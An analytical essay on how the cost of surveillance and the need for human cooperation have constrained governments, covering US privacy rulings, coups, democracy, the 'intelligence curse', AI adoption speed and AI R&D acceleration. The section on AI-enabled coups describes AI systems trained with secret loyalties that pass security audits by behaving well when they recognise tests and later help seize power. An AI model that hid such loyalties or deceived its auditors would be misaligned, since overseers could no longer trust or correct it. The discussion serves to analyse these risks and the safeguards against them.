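Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it cost US federal agents to track one person. A covert team needs five cars, with one agent in each, so that one can follow whichever way the target turns. At $50 an hour for each agent and about $5 an hour for each car, the team costs $275 an hour. With a GPS tracker, two agents spend an hour fitting the device and another hour removing it, which costs $200, plus $40 a month for the tracking service.

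| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $800 | $1.19 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

The car team costs 770 times as much as the GPS tracker. The beeper saves much less than the tracker because two agents still have to sit in a car within a few miles of the target, day and night.

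The legal scholar Harry Surden calls this kind of protection a structural right. No law grants it, but the expense of surveillance prevents most of what a law might otherwise have to forbid.

### How American courts responded

In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered whether journalists could make the FBI release a man's criminal record. Much of the information was already public but scattered among courthouses and police stations. The court held that he had a privacy interest in its "practical obscurity" and that the FBI could withhold the compiled record.

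In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant. Five relied on the fact that officers had attached a device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, based his argument on how much work such tracking used to take. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Only an unusually important investigation could have justified four weeks of work by a large team.

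Another legal scholar, Orin Kerr, explains rulings like this with a theory of "equilibrium-adjustment". When a technology gives the police more power, courts tighten the rules, and when it helps criminals, they loosen them. Bankston and Soltani proposed measuring the imbalance by cost. Under their test, using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. This fits the earlier cases. The court had allowed beepers on public roads in 1983, and following someone with five cars cost only about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper. Using a beeper cost almost 300 times as much as using GPS.

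They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem is that they compare each technique with the one before it. If three successive techniques each cut the hourly cost to a fifth, it falls from $275 to $2.20, a factor of 125, but no single step reaches ten. A court could avoid this by comparing the new technique with a much older one, which Kerr's theory allows.

The courts have kept adjusting the law to new technology. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a week or more of location records from a phone company. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this to about two hours of location data from Google. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make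 Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of a credit union. Justice Elena Kagan came close to stating Kerr's theory when she wrote, in a line quoted by CyberScoop, that if people could reasonably expect to keep something from the government, the arrival of a new technology should not change that.

Alito dissented, partly because the period was so short. That is consistent with his 2012 opinion, in which he accepted brief tracking on public streets.

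The law adapted, but slowly. The robbery took place in May 2019, and for years police sent Google thousands of such warrants annually. By the time of the ruling, Google had stopped keeping location histories on its own servers. The ruling probably won't help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. It matters mainly for the many other apps that still collect locations.

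### When a machine can read the files

Bankston and Soltani counted the cost of acquiring location data but not the cost of reviewing it. The cost of review also protected people, because a government could collect far more data than its staff could read.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent needs an hour a week to review one person's location records. Four weeks of this work would cost $200, more than six times what Sprint charged for the data. An agent working 50 hours a week can cover 50 people, so monitoring a city of a million would take 20,000 agents and cost $200 million every four weeks. If an AI system could do the same work for $1 a person, the cost would fall to $1 million, and the government would need hardly any agents.

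AI surveillance of citizens was one of the issues in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Amodei wrote that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

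The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no further restriction was needed because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security points out that this assumes, without saying so, that analysing purchased data doesn't count as surveillance. OpenAI had said that its own agreement with the Pentagon banned mass domestic surveillance, but Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported at the start of March that the agreement did not explicitly prohibit using purchased data. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told Gizmodo that the Pentagon was already legally buying data on Americans. In a brief to a federal appeals court that month, the ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic and described the dangers of applying AI to the data government agencies collect.

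None of this proves that the Pentagon planned to watch the whole population. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), thought it unlikely, given the restrictions in American law. But citizens used to be protected whatever the state intended, because nobody could read a million people's records. They now depend more on legal limits, and *Chatrie* did not settle what agencies may do with data they buy, because it concerned data that police had demanded from a company.

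### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A government that knows what its critics are doing still needs people to arrest them, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other officers took over and the army crushed the protests.

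How much protection refusal gives depends on how many people a plot needs. If n people have to take part and each has a probability r of refusing or informing on the others, the chance that all of them go along is:

P(everyone complies) = (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose r, the chance that an officer refuses, is 5%. A plot that needs 100 officers then has a 0.6% chance of getting them all to comply. If machines can do most of the work and the plot needs only ten officers, the chance rises to 60%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since many will join whichever side they expect to win. The formula therefore exaggerates how hard it is to recruit 100 people, but it still shows why replacing people with machines could make a plot much easier to carry out.

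*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways security forces tie a government to its people. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, those forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. AI could weaken both ties and also help a government predict and prevent unrest.

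*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, might use AI more capable than people to seize power, including in an established democracy. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Leaders of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems they sell to the armed forces, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could gain exclusive access to AI that is better than any person at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to build up their power until they can take over.

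The proposed safeguards are meant to restore some of the lost obstacles. AI companies would make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share access to their best systems among several groups. Governments would set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee AI companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

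The formula shows why the number of suppliers matters. If an army replaces 90 officers with 90 copies of one model, the copies will mostly respond the same way to the same orders, so they don't provide 90 separate chances of refusal. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of refusing to help with a coup. With one supplier, the plotters get the model's help half the time, however many copies they use. If they need models from three suppliers, each with the same 50% chance of refusing, and the refusals are independent, they get the help they need one time in eight. But the refusals might well not be independent if the three models were trained in similar ways on similar data.

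Audits may also miss a secret loyalty, because a model that has one has a strong incentive to behave well when it recognises a test, and current models often recognise tests. Governments may object to suppliers that build in refusals, as the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restriction on surveillance.

Replacing officers with machines could make coups more or less likely, depending on whom the machines obey and who can change their instructions. Human officers have attempted hundreds of coups since 1950, so an army whose AI systems reliably refused unlawful orders could be safer than one that depends on the loyalty of its generals. Armies in 2026 still need large numbers of people, so the question is mostly about the future.

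### Why rulers gave ordinary people a say

Nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since the first ones appeared. Democracy has been common for only about two centuries, roughly as long as it lasted in some ancient Greek cities before disappearing. That is too short to show that it will last, so it matters what caused it to spread.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have an influential explanation. In a simplified form, elites accept democracy when:

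D < R

Here D is what elites expect to lose from the policies voters would choose, and R is what they expect to lose from revolts, strikes and disobedience if they refuse to share power.

Industry lowered D. Poor farmers could demand that the state divide up a landowner's estate, but dividing up a car factory would wreck it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers gained from schools because they needed educated workers. Industry also raised R. People in cities could quickly form large crowds, governments needed mass armies, and a strike in one place could stop production in many others.

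Full automation could reverse both changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, and machines could help break up protests, so R would fall. D would rise because people without wages would have more reason to vote for heavy redistribution, and because taking the income from an automated factory would disrupt production less.

The theory explains only part of the history. India became a democracy while most of its people still worked on the land, and Germany was heavily industrialised when it became a dictatorship in 1933. Culture and chance also matter. If the theory is even partly right, though, automation would remove some of the support that democracy has had since the Industrial Revolution.

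Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument about the economy and culture as well as the state. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers can spend because they work.

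This scenario doesn't require anyone to plan a takeover or AI to improve suddenly. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that hand decisions to AI, and countries that rely on human officials and soldiers fall behind countries that don't. Losses in one area then spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect those workers.

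They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, with lower crime and better public services, but have little influence over what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice from statistics on growth or living standards.

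### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares states funded by AI with rentier states, which get most of their income from a natural resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their people. Rentier states often have poorer populations than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that one cause is a lack of incentive, since a ruler with an oil field earns nothing extra by building schools. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in ordinary people for the same reason.

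The formula y = b(T) · x can describe this incentive, where x is the number of children a state educates and y is the effect on its treasury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that schooling costs $100,000 per child and raises the taxes that person later pays by $150,000. Then b is $50,000, and even a selfish ruler will want schools. If AI takes over much of the work that educated people do and the extra tax falls to $60,000, b reverses to −$40,000. Each additional pupil then costs the treasury money, even if the schools teach as well as before.

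People sometimes reply that some jobs, such as teaching, will survive because customers want a human to do them. Drago and Laine answer that parents' preference for human teachers won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools.

### How good is the comparison with oil?

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine attribute the difference to institutions. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after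 discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, each was ruled by one autocrat for decades, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

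The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to fear. Rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend money on their people to stay in power, while those who feel secure keep it. If they are right, Omanis whose work the treasury didn't need still had some hold over their ruler because they could rebel. AI that made rebellion hopeless would remove that hold too.

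Researchers also disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had previously gone mostly to foreign companies. Their explanation suggests that a resource's effect depends on who receives the money.

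Oil states are only a partial test of the argument, because they still need people to run the ministries, guard the palace and keep the oil flowing. They show what happens when a state depends less on its citizens, but not what would happen if it didn't depend on them at all. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that AI does not run out.

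The comparison with oil could also make AI look worse than it is. An oil field gives its owner a large income because nobody else can pump the same oil. If many companies sell similar AI models, competition will push prices down, and much of the benefit will go to customers instead of a few owners. A ruler might then have no single source of wealth to live off, although the owners of land, power stations and chip factories could still make large profits.

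### Institutions, ownership and law

Elections would not disappear just because the state's taxes came from somewhere else. Drago and Laine themselves say that powerful organisations care about people for two reasons, the money they bring in and their effect on who stays in power. A politician who needs votes still has the second reason to care about voters who pay no tax. Democracies already spend heavily on pensions and healthcare for retired people, who no longer do paid work, partly because so many of them vote.

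That example is encouraging, but retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves and whom the state still needs. If the whole population lived on government payments, it would have no such allies. Institutions can outlast their original causes, as portage towns outlasted the river trade, but nobody was trying to close those towns, whereas some people might want to dismantle the institutions that protect citizens. Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia but argue that incentives tend to overcome it in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that most farming societies became hierarchical while industrial ones had reason to give people more freedom. His evidence covers changes that took centuries, so it is little help in estimating how long a democracy could resist those incentives.

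Governments could also spread the ownership of AI, so that people receive a share of the profits in place of wages. Alaska has paid most of its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Dividends can replace the income from wages, but not workers' bargaining power. Workers can harm the economy by striking, and people who live on dividends have no similar leverage. Alaska's dividend has also always depended on politics. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

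Law can also adapt. In the American privacy rulings, judges used legal rules to restore a protection that the high cost of surveillance had previously provided. But a legal limit works only if officials obey it. High costs also constrained governments that ignored the law, which had trouble paying for surveillance when it required 20,000 agents.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks arguments like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out too much of how societies behave. In their scenario, each change strengthens the next and meets hardly any resistance. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and governments have restricted or redirected those technologies. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most capable systems arrive, because people act on what they expect to happen. The future could therefore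 branch or reverse at many points instead of moving steadily in one direction.

This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but a weaker objection to the underlying argument. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer that those people might fail because political, economic and cultural pressures reinforce one another. The opposition that Jedlička expects would rely on strikes, votes, protests and sympathetic officials, and automation could weaken most of these. So resistance is most likely to work early, while the state still depends on the people resisting. How long that period lasts depends partly on how quickly organisations adopt AI.

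### Is the condition failing yet?

The state still depends economically on its people, judging by the figures that Kulveit and colleagues give. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed close to 60% for over a century, through electricity, computers and the internet. But those technologies left people with other work to do, so this record is weak evidence about the effect of a machine that could do nearly all work.

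Drago and Laine suggest a signpost based on where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If government accounts come to look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo, they expect the intelligence curse to be taking hold. The signpost measures dependence reasonably well, but it can't show whether people will suffer, since it would apply to both Norway and Congo.

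Employment figures are easier to get, but they can miss a fall in the state's dependence on workers or suggest one that hasn't happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government raises 80 units of revenue from taxes on wages and spending and 20 from companies. AI then quadruples company taxes to 80, and nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. Workers now provide half the revenue instead of four-fifths. A general strike that halved the taxes on wages and spending would once have cost the government 40% of its income, and now it would cost 25%. Employment figures would not change. In an ordinary recession, many people lose their jobs, but the state does not become less dependent on them in the long run.

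The important measure for surveillance and force is how many people have to cooperate. Auditors could record how many analysts a security agency needs for each million people whose data it searches, and how many officers have to approve an operation before armed machines can carry it out. If those numbers fell by a factor of ten within a few years, citizens' protection would be weakening even if the government had not yet misused its new power.

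## Does slow adoption give society time to adapt?

Organisations usually take years to change how they work, and while they still depend on people, those people can adapt to AI or organise against it. Some researchers therefore expect society to have decades to adjust, even if the technology improves very quickly.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call those technologies normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

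"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with those methods. Adoption comes later, when people and firms start using the products and reorganise their work around them. A new method can appear suddenly, but there are limits to how fast companies can build products and how fast people and firms can adopt them.

Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, and they also had to find new ways to hire, train and manage workers. A similar lag can exist even when many people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

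Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch a case early. The need for real-world experience can also slow a product's development, as it did with self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads.

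Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think people would either approve actions without really checking them or slow the firm down so much that it lost to less careful rivals. They prefer audits, live monitoring, tight limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs. They expect most companies to want such controls, since unreliable AI is bad for business. For example, Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the self-driving industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Where business incentives aren't enough, they want regulators to intervene. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

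### What the argument depends on

The essay gives reasons for most of its conditions, so the drivers are fairly easy to identify.

| Condition | Driver |
|---|---|
| Organisations take years to reorganise around AI | People have to change their habits, and much of what a firm knows is not written down |
| High-stakes products need real-world experience | Mistakes are costly, and simulations leave out too much |
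| Firms wait before using AI in dangerous settings | Regulators and courts can punish those that move too early |
| Harm comes mainly from AI in wide use | A developer can't do much damage with a model that only its own staff use |
| People with AI tools can do about as well as AI alone | Few real tasks depend on superhuman speed |

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to test the last condition. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

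The condition about wide use matters most for AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Faster research alone therefore doesn't refute their argument. The argument would fail if better AI also shortened the delay in adoption, or if a few organisations could use AI to cause great harm before it was widely adopted.

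### Can AI get round the delay?

AI agents might do some of the work of adopting AI, such as rewriting a firm's old software, writing the manuals and answering questions from staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory it was installed in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that the networking company Cisco plans to have a team of two rewrite 98% of its old code within two years. If the plan works, two people will have done a job that has held up many large companies.

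However, AI can't handle every part of adoption. An agent that can rewrite a payroll system overnight still can't give the employees' consent or take legal responsibility for a patient. Mowshowitz also quotes the head of a freight company who asked a large European logistics firm how it used AI. The firm replied that it couldn't use AI because of German works councils, elected staff bodies with a say in changes at work.

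Critics can also argue that a few heavy users matter more than the average firm. Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms of equal size, and AI does 1% of the work in 990 of them and 90% in the other ten. Across the economy, AI does about 1.9% of the work, which looks like very slow adoption. But the ten heavy users account for nearly half of everything AI does, and they may already have changed radically.

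How much time slow adoption gives society depends on who the heavy users are. If they are a few furniture makers, society still has plenty of time. Criminal hackers are more worrying, because they don't wait for a regulator's approval and one group can do a lot of damage. AI developers may matter most, because they use AI to build more capable AI.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified how far their argument extends in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with researchers who had written a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should look out for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster inside a company. They still disagreed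 about how likely any of this was in the near future.

### How much do people use AI?

AI adoption has been extremely fast when measured by the number of users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. But these figures don't measure how much each person relies on AI, so someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who delegates most of their job to it.

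Spending is a better guide to how intensively people use AI. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million with Anthropic over the previous twelve months.

Many large firms have barely started using AI. Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz, says about half of the 500 largest American companies have adopted it, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI says he still occasionally meets firms in the top 100 that have no coding agents. These are remarks on social media, not surveys, but they fit the revenue figures if a small number of customers use AI very heavily and most use it little. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption still describes the typical large company fairly well.

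### AI research inside AI companies

AI developers have adopted their own products much faster. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and Anthropic put the share above 90% for September. Anthropic also estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

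Few of the obstacles in the table apply here. The staff are experts in AI, much of the work is already done in software, and no regulator has to approve a new internal tool. Competition also pushes the company to move quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's share-offering documents to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

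Even if AI writes a large share of code, that doesn't prove research is going faster. In a METR trial, experienced software developers were 19% slower when they used AI tools from early 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that tools from late 2025 probably sped developers up, but it struggled to measure by how much. Some participants kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, which made the remaining tasks unrepresentative. Developers' own estimates of the benefit have also been unreliable.

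METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind that conclusion. The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On that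 guess, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate should be treated with caution, partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but points out that the results for public models alone could also fit a steady trend with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*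 that measurement is also getting harder.

Anthropic expects more acceleration. Rijo reports that the company added a warning to its share-offering filing on 2 November, saying it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet this definition, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already passed an early-warning threshold.

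A developer can now use an unreleased model to build a more capable one. This doesn't make a hospital or a law firm adopt AI any sooner, but it weakens the condition that harm comes mainly from AI in wide use. Faster progress also reduces what society gains from a given delay. If a regulator spends five years learning how to handle a type of AI product, and progress stays twice as fast as before, the models will change as much in that time as they once would have in ten years. The rules may be out of date when they arrive, even though adoption took as long as expected.

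### Amdahl's law

Speeding up most of a job can speed up the whole job by surprisingly little. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original work that gets faster, s is how many times faster that share gets, and S is how many times faster the whole job gets.

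Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 50 times faster, and people have to do the other ten days' worth at the old speed. The automated part now takes 1.8 days, so the project takes 11.8 days and is about 8.5 times faster:

S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) = 1 / 0.118 ≈ 8.5

The human part of the work used to take 10% of the time and now takes 85%, so further improvements in AI save little time unless they shorten that part.

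| Speed of the automated 90% | Time for the other 10% | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 10 days | 19 days | 5.3 |
| 50 times faster | 10 days | 11.8 days | 8.5 |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 days | 10.1 days | 9.9 |
| 50 times faster | 5 days | 6.8 days | 14.7 |
| 50 times faster | 0.2 days (also automated) | 2 days | 50 |

Increasing the AI's speed-up on its part of the work from 50 times to 1,000 times saves less than two days, while halving the time the human part takes saves five. Once AI can also do the human part 50 times faster, the speed-up for the whole project rises from 8.5 times to 50 times, because no part still runs at human speed.

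Amdahl's law therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only while people have to do the remaining step. It also means that a long period of modest gains is weak evidence about what comes next. Someone who watched AI improve from 50 to 1,000 times human speed would see the project barely speed up. Shortly before the last step was automated, they might conclude that better AI had stopped mattering.

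The law assumes a fixed project whose parts can't replace one another, but researchers can often substitute one kind of work for another. They might use cheap AI labour to choose their experiments more carefully, and so run fewer of them. They might also skip some of the checking, which would save time but reduce safety.

### How hard are the bottlenecks in AI research?

Cotra uses a formula in which plentiful labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. Progress in training methods is proportional to

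√(labour × computing power for experiments)

Progress comes from more training compute as well as better training methods. So if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress through better methods, those methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If computing power for experiments hasn't grown any faster, labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

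The two formulas give very different forecasts. Under Cotra's, 100 times as much labour would make methods improve ten times as fast, and the speedup has no upper limit. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments took half the original time and AI couldn't shorten them, research could never go more than twice as fast, however much labour AI supplied.

METR's result counts against very tight limits of that kind. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling with no sign of a shortage of computing power rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have predicted, though computing power could still become a limit later. By Amdahl's law, a true doubling means that the part AI can't speed up was less than half of the original work. But METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 instead of 2, in which case that part could have been as much as 77%.

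Computing power is already expensive enough to strain an AI company's finances. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and Rijo reports that the company mainly blames two costs. The larger was $5.0 billion for computing power bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. A company short of computing power has to choose between serving customers, training models and running experiments, and faster researchers increase the demand.

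Judgement is harder to measure. The Decoder described a METR study in August of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI working alone had contributed little, and human contestants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so knowing which ideas to drop early is valuable. The study didn't cover people and AI working together, which is how most AI research happens. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

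In other sciences, testing is often the bottleneck. If AI speeds up the earlier stages but not testing, testing will take up most of the remaining time, as the human part did in the 100-day project.

Chemists may have to wait weeks for a reaction or a delivery, and researchers running a drug trial have to wait for patients to get better or worse. Most experiments in AI research, however, run on computers, and an AI agent can start them, watch them and read the results. The bottlenecks that protect society from sudden change in medicine may therefore be much weaker in AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a 2029 that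 looks mostly normal.

### Slow transitions can still do harm

Even if adoption takes decades, people may suffer while it happens. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, although farming eventually supported far larger and richer societies. In nineteenth-century Britain, people in crowded industrial towns died younger than people in the countryside, and children were especially at risk.

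Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring familiar problems such as inequality. They list industries that neglected safety until regulators forced them to change, including steamboat travel, mining, meatpacking and clothing manufacturing. They use these cases to show that regulation works, but many workers and passengers died before it made these industries safer.

Harm of this kind isn't inevitable. Vaccines and clean water helped people almost from the start, perhaps because they improved health directly, whereas steam engines first changed where people lived and who had power over them.

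Time to adapt helps only if people know what to fix and those in charge are willing to fix it. James Watt's improved steam engine came into use in the 1770s, and Parliament passed its main Public Health Act in 1875. For much of the century in between, most doctors blamed cholera on bad air. Even after John Snow traced an outbreak to a London water pump in 1854, many local taxpayers objected to the cost of sewers.

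## When should a safety argument be replaced, and will there be warning?

Replacing a protection takes time, so people have to start while the old one still works. Cryptographers, who design codes that keep messages secret and prove who sent them, have more practice at this than most people. They state in advance what each code depends on.

### Hardness assumptions

RSA, one of the codes that protect web traffic, uses a large number made by multiplying two primes. Everyone can know the product, but reading the messages requires the two primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easier than starting with 3,233 and finding the two primes. The numbers in real use have more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to find their primes on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

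A hardness assumption is the claim that attackers cannot solve a particular mathematical problem with the time and computers they have. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that for many codes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve the underlying problem efficiently. The proof does not show that the problem is hard. For RSA, the main evidence of hardness is that people have looked for a fast way to factor large numbers and failed. People have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti says in an interview that a code is typically only as secure as the best known attack allows.

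People can calculate years ahead how some codes will fail. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its keys were 56 bits long, so there were 2⁵⁶ (about 7.2 × 10¹⁶) possible keys. An attacker could always try them all, so DES was safe only while that cost too much. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so trying every key would have taken about nine days.

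Earlier that year, a senior official at the US Justice Department had argued that police could not feasibly read DES messages, because breaking a single one had taken 14,000 computers four months. Those were ordinary computers, whereas the foundation's machine used chips designed only to break DES.

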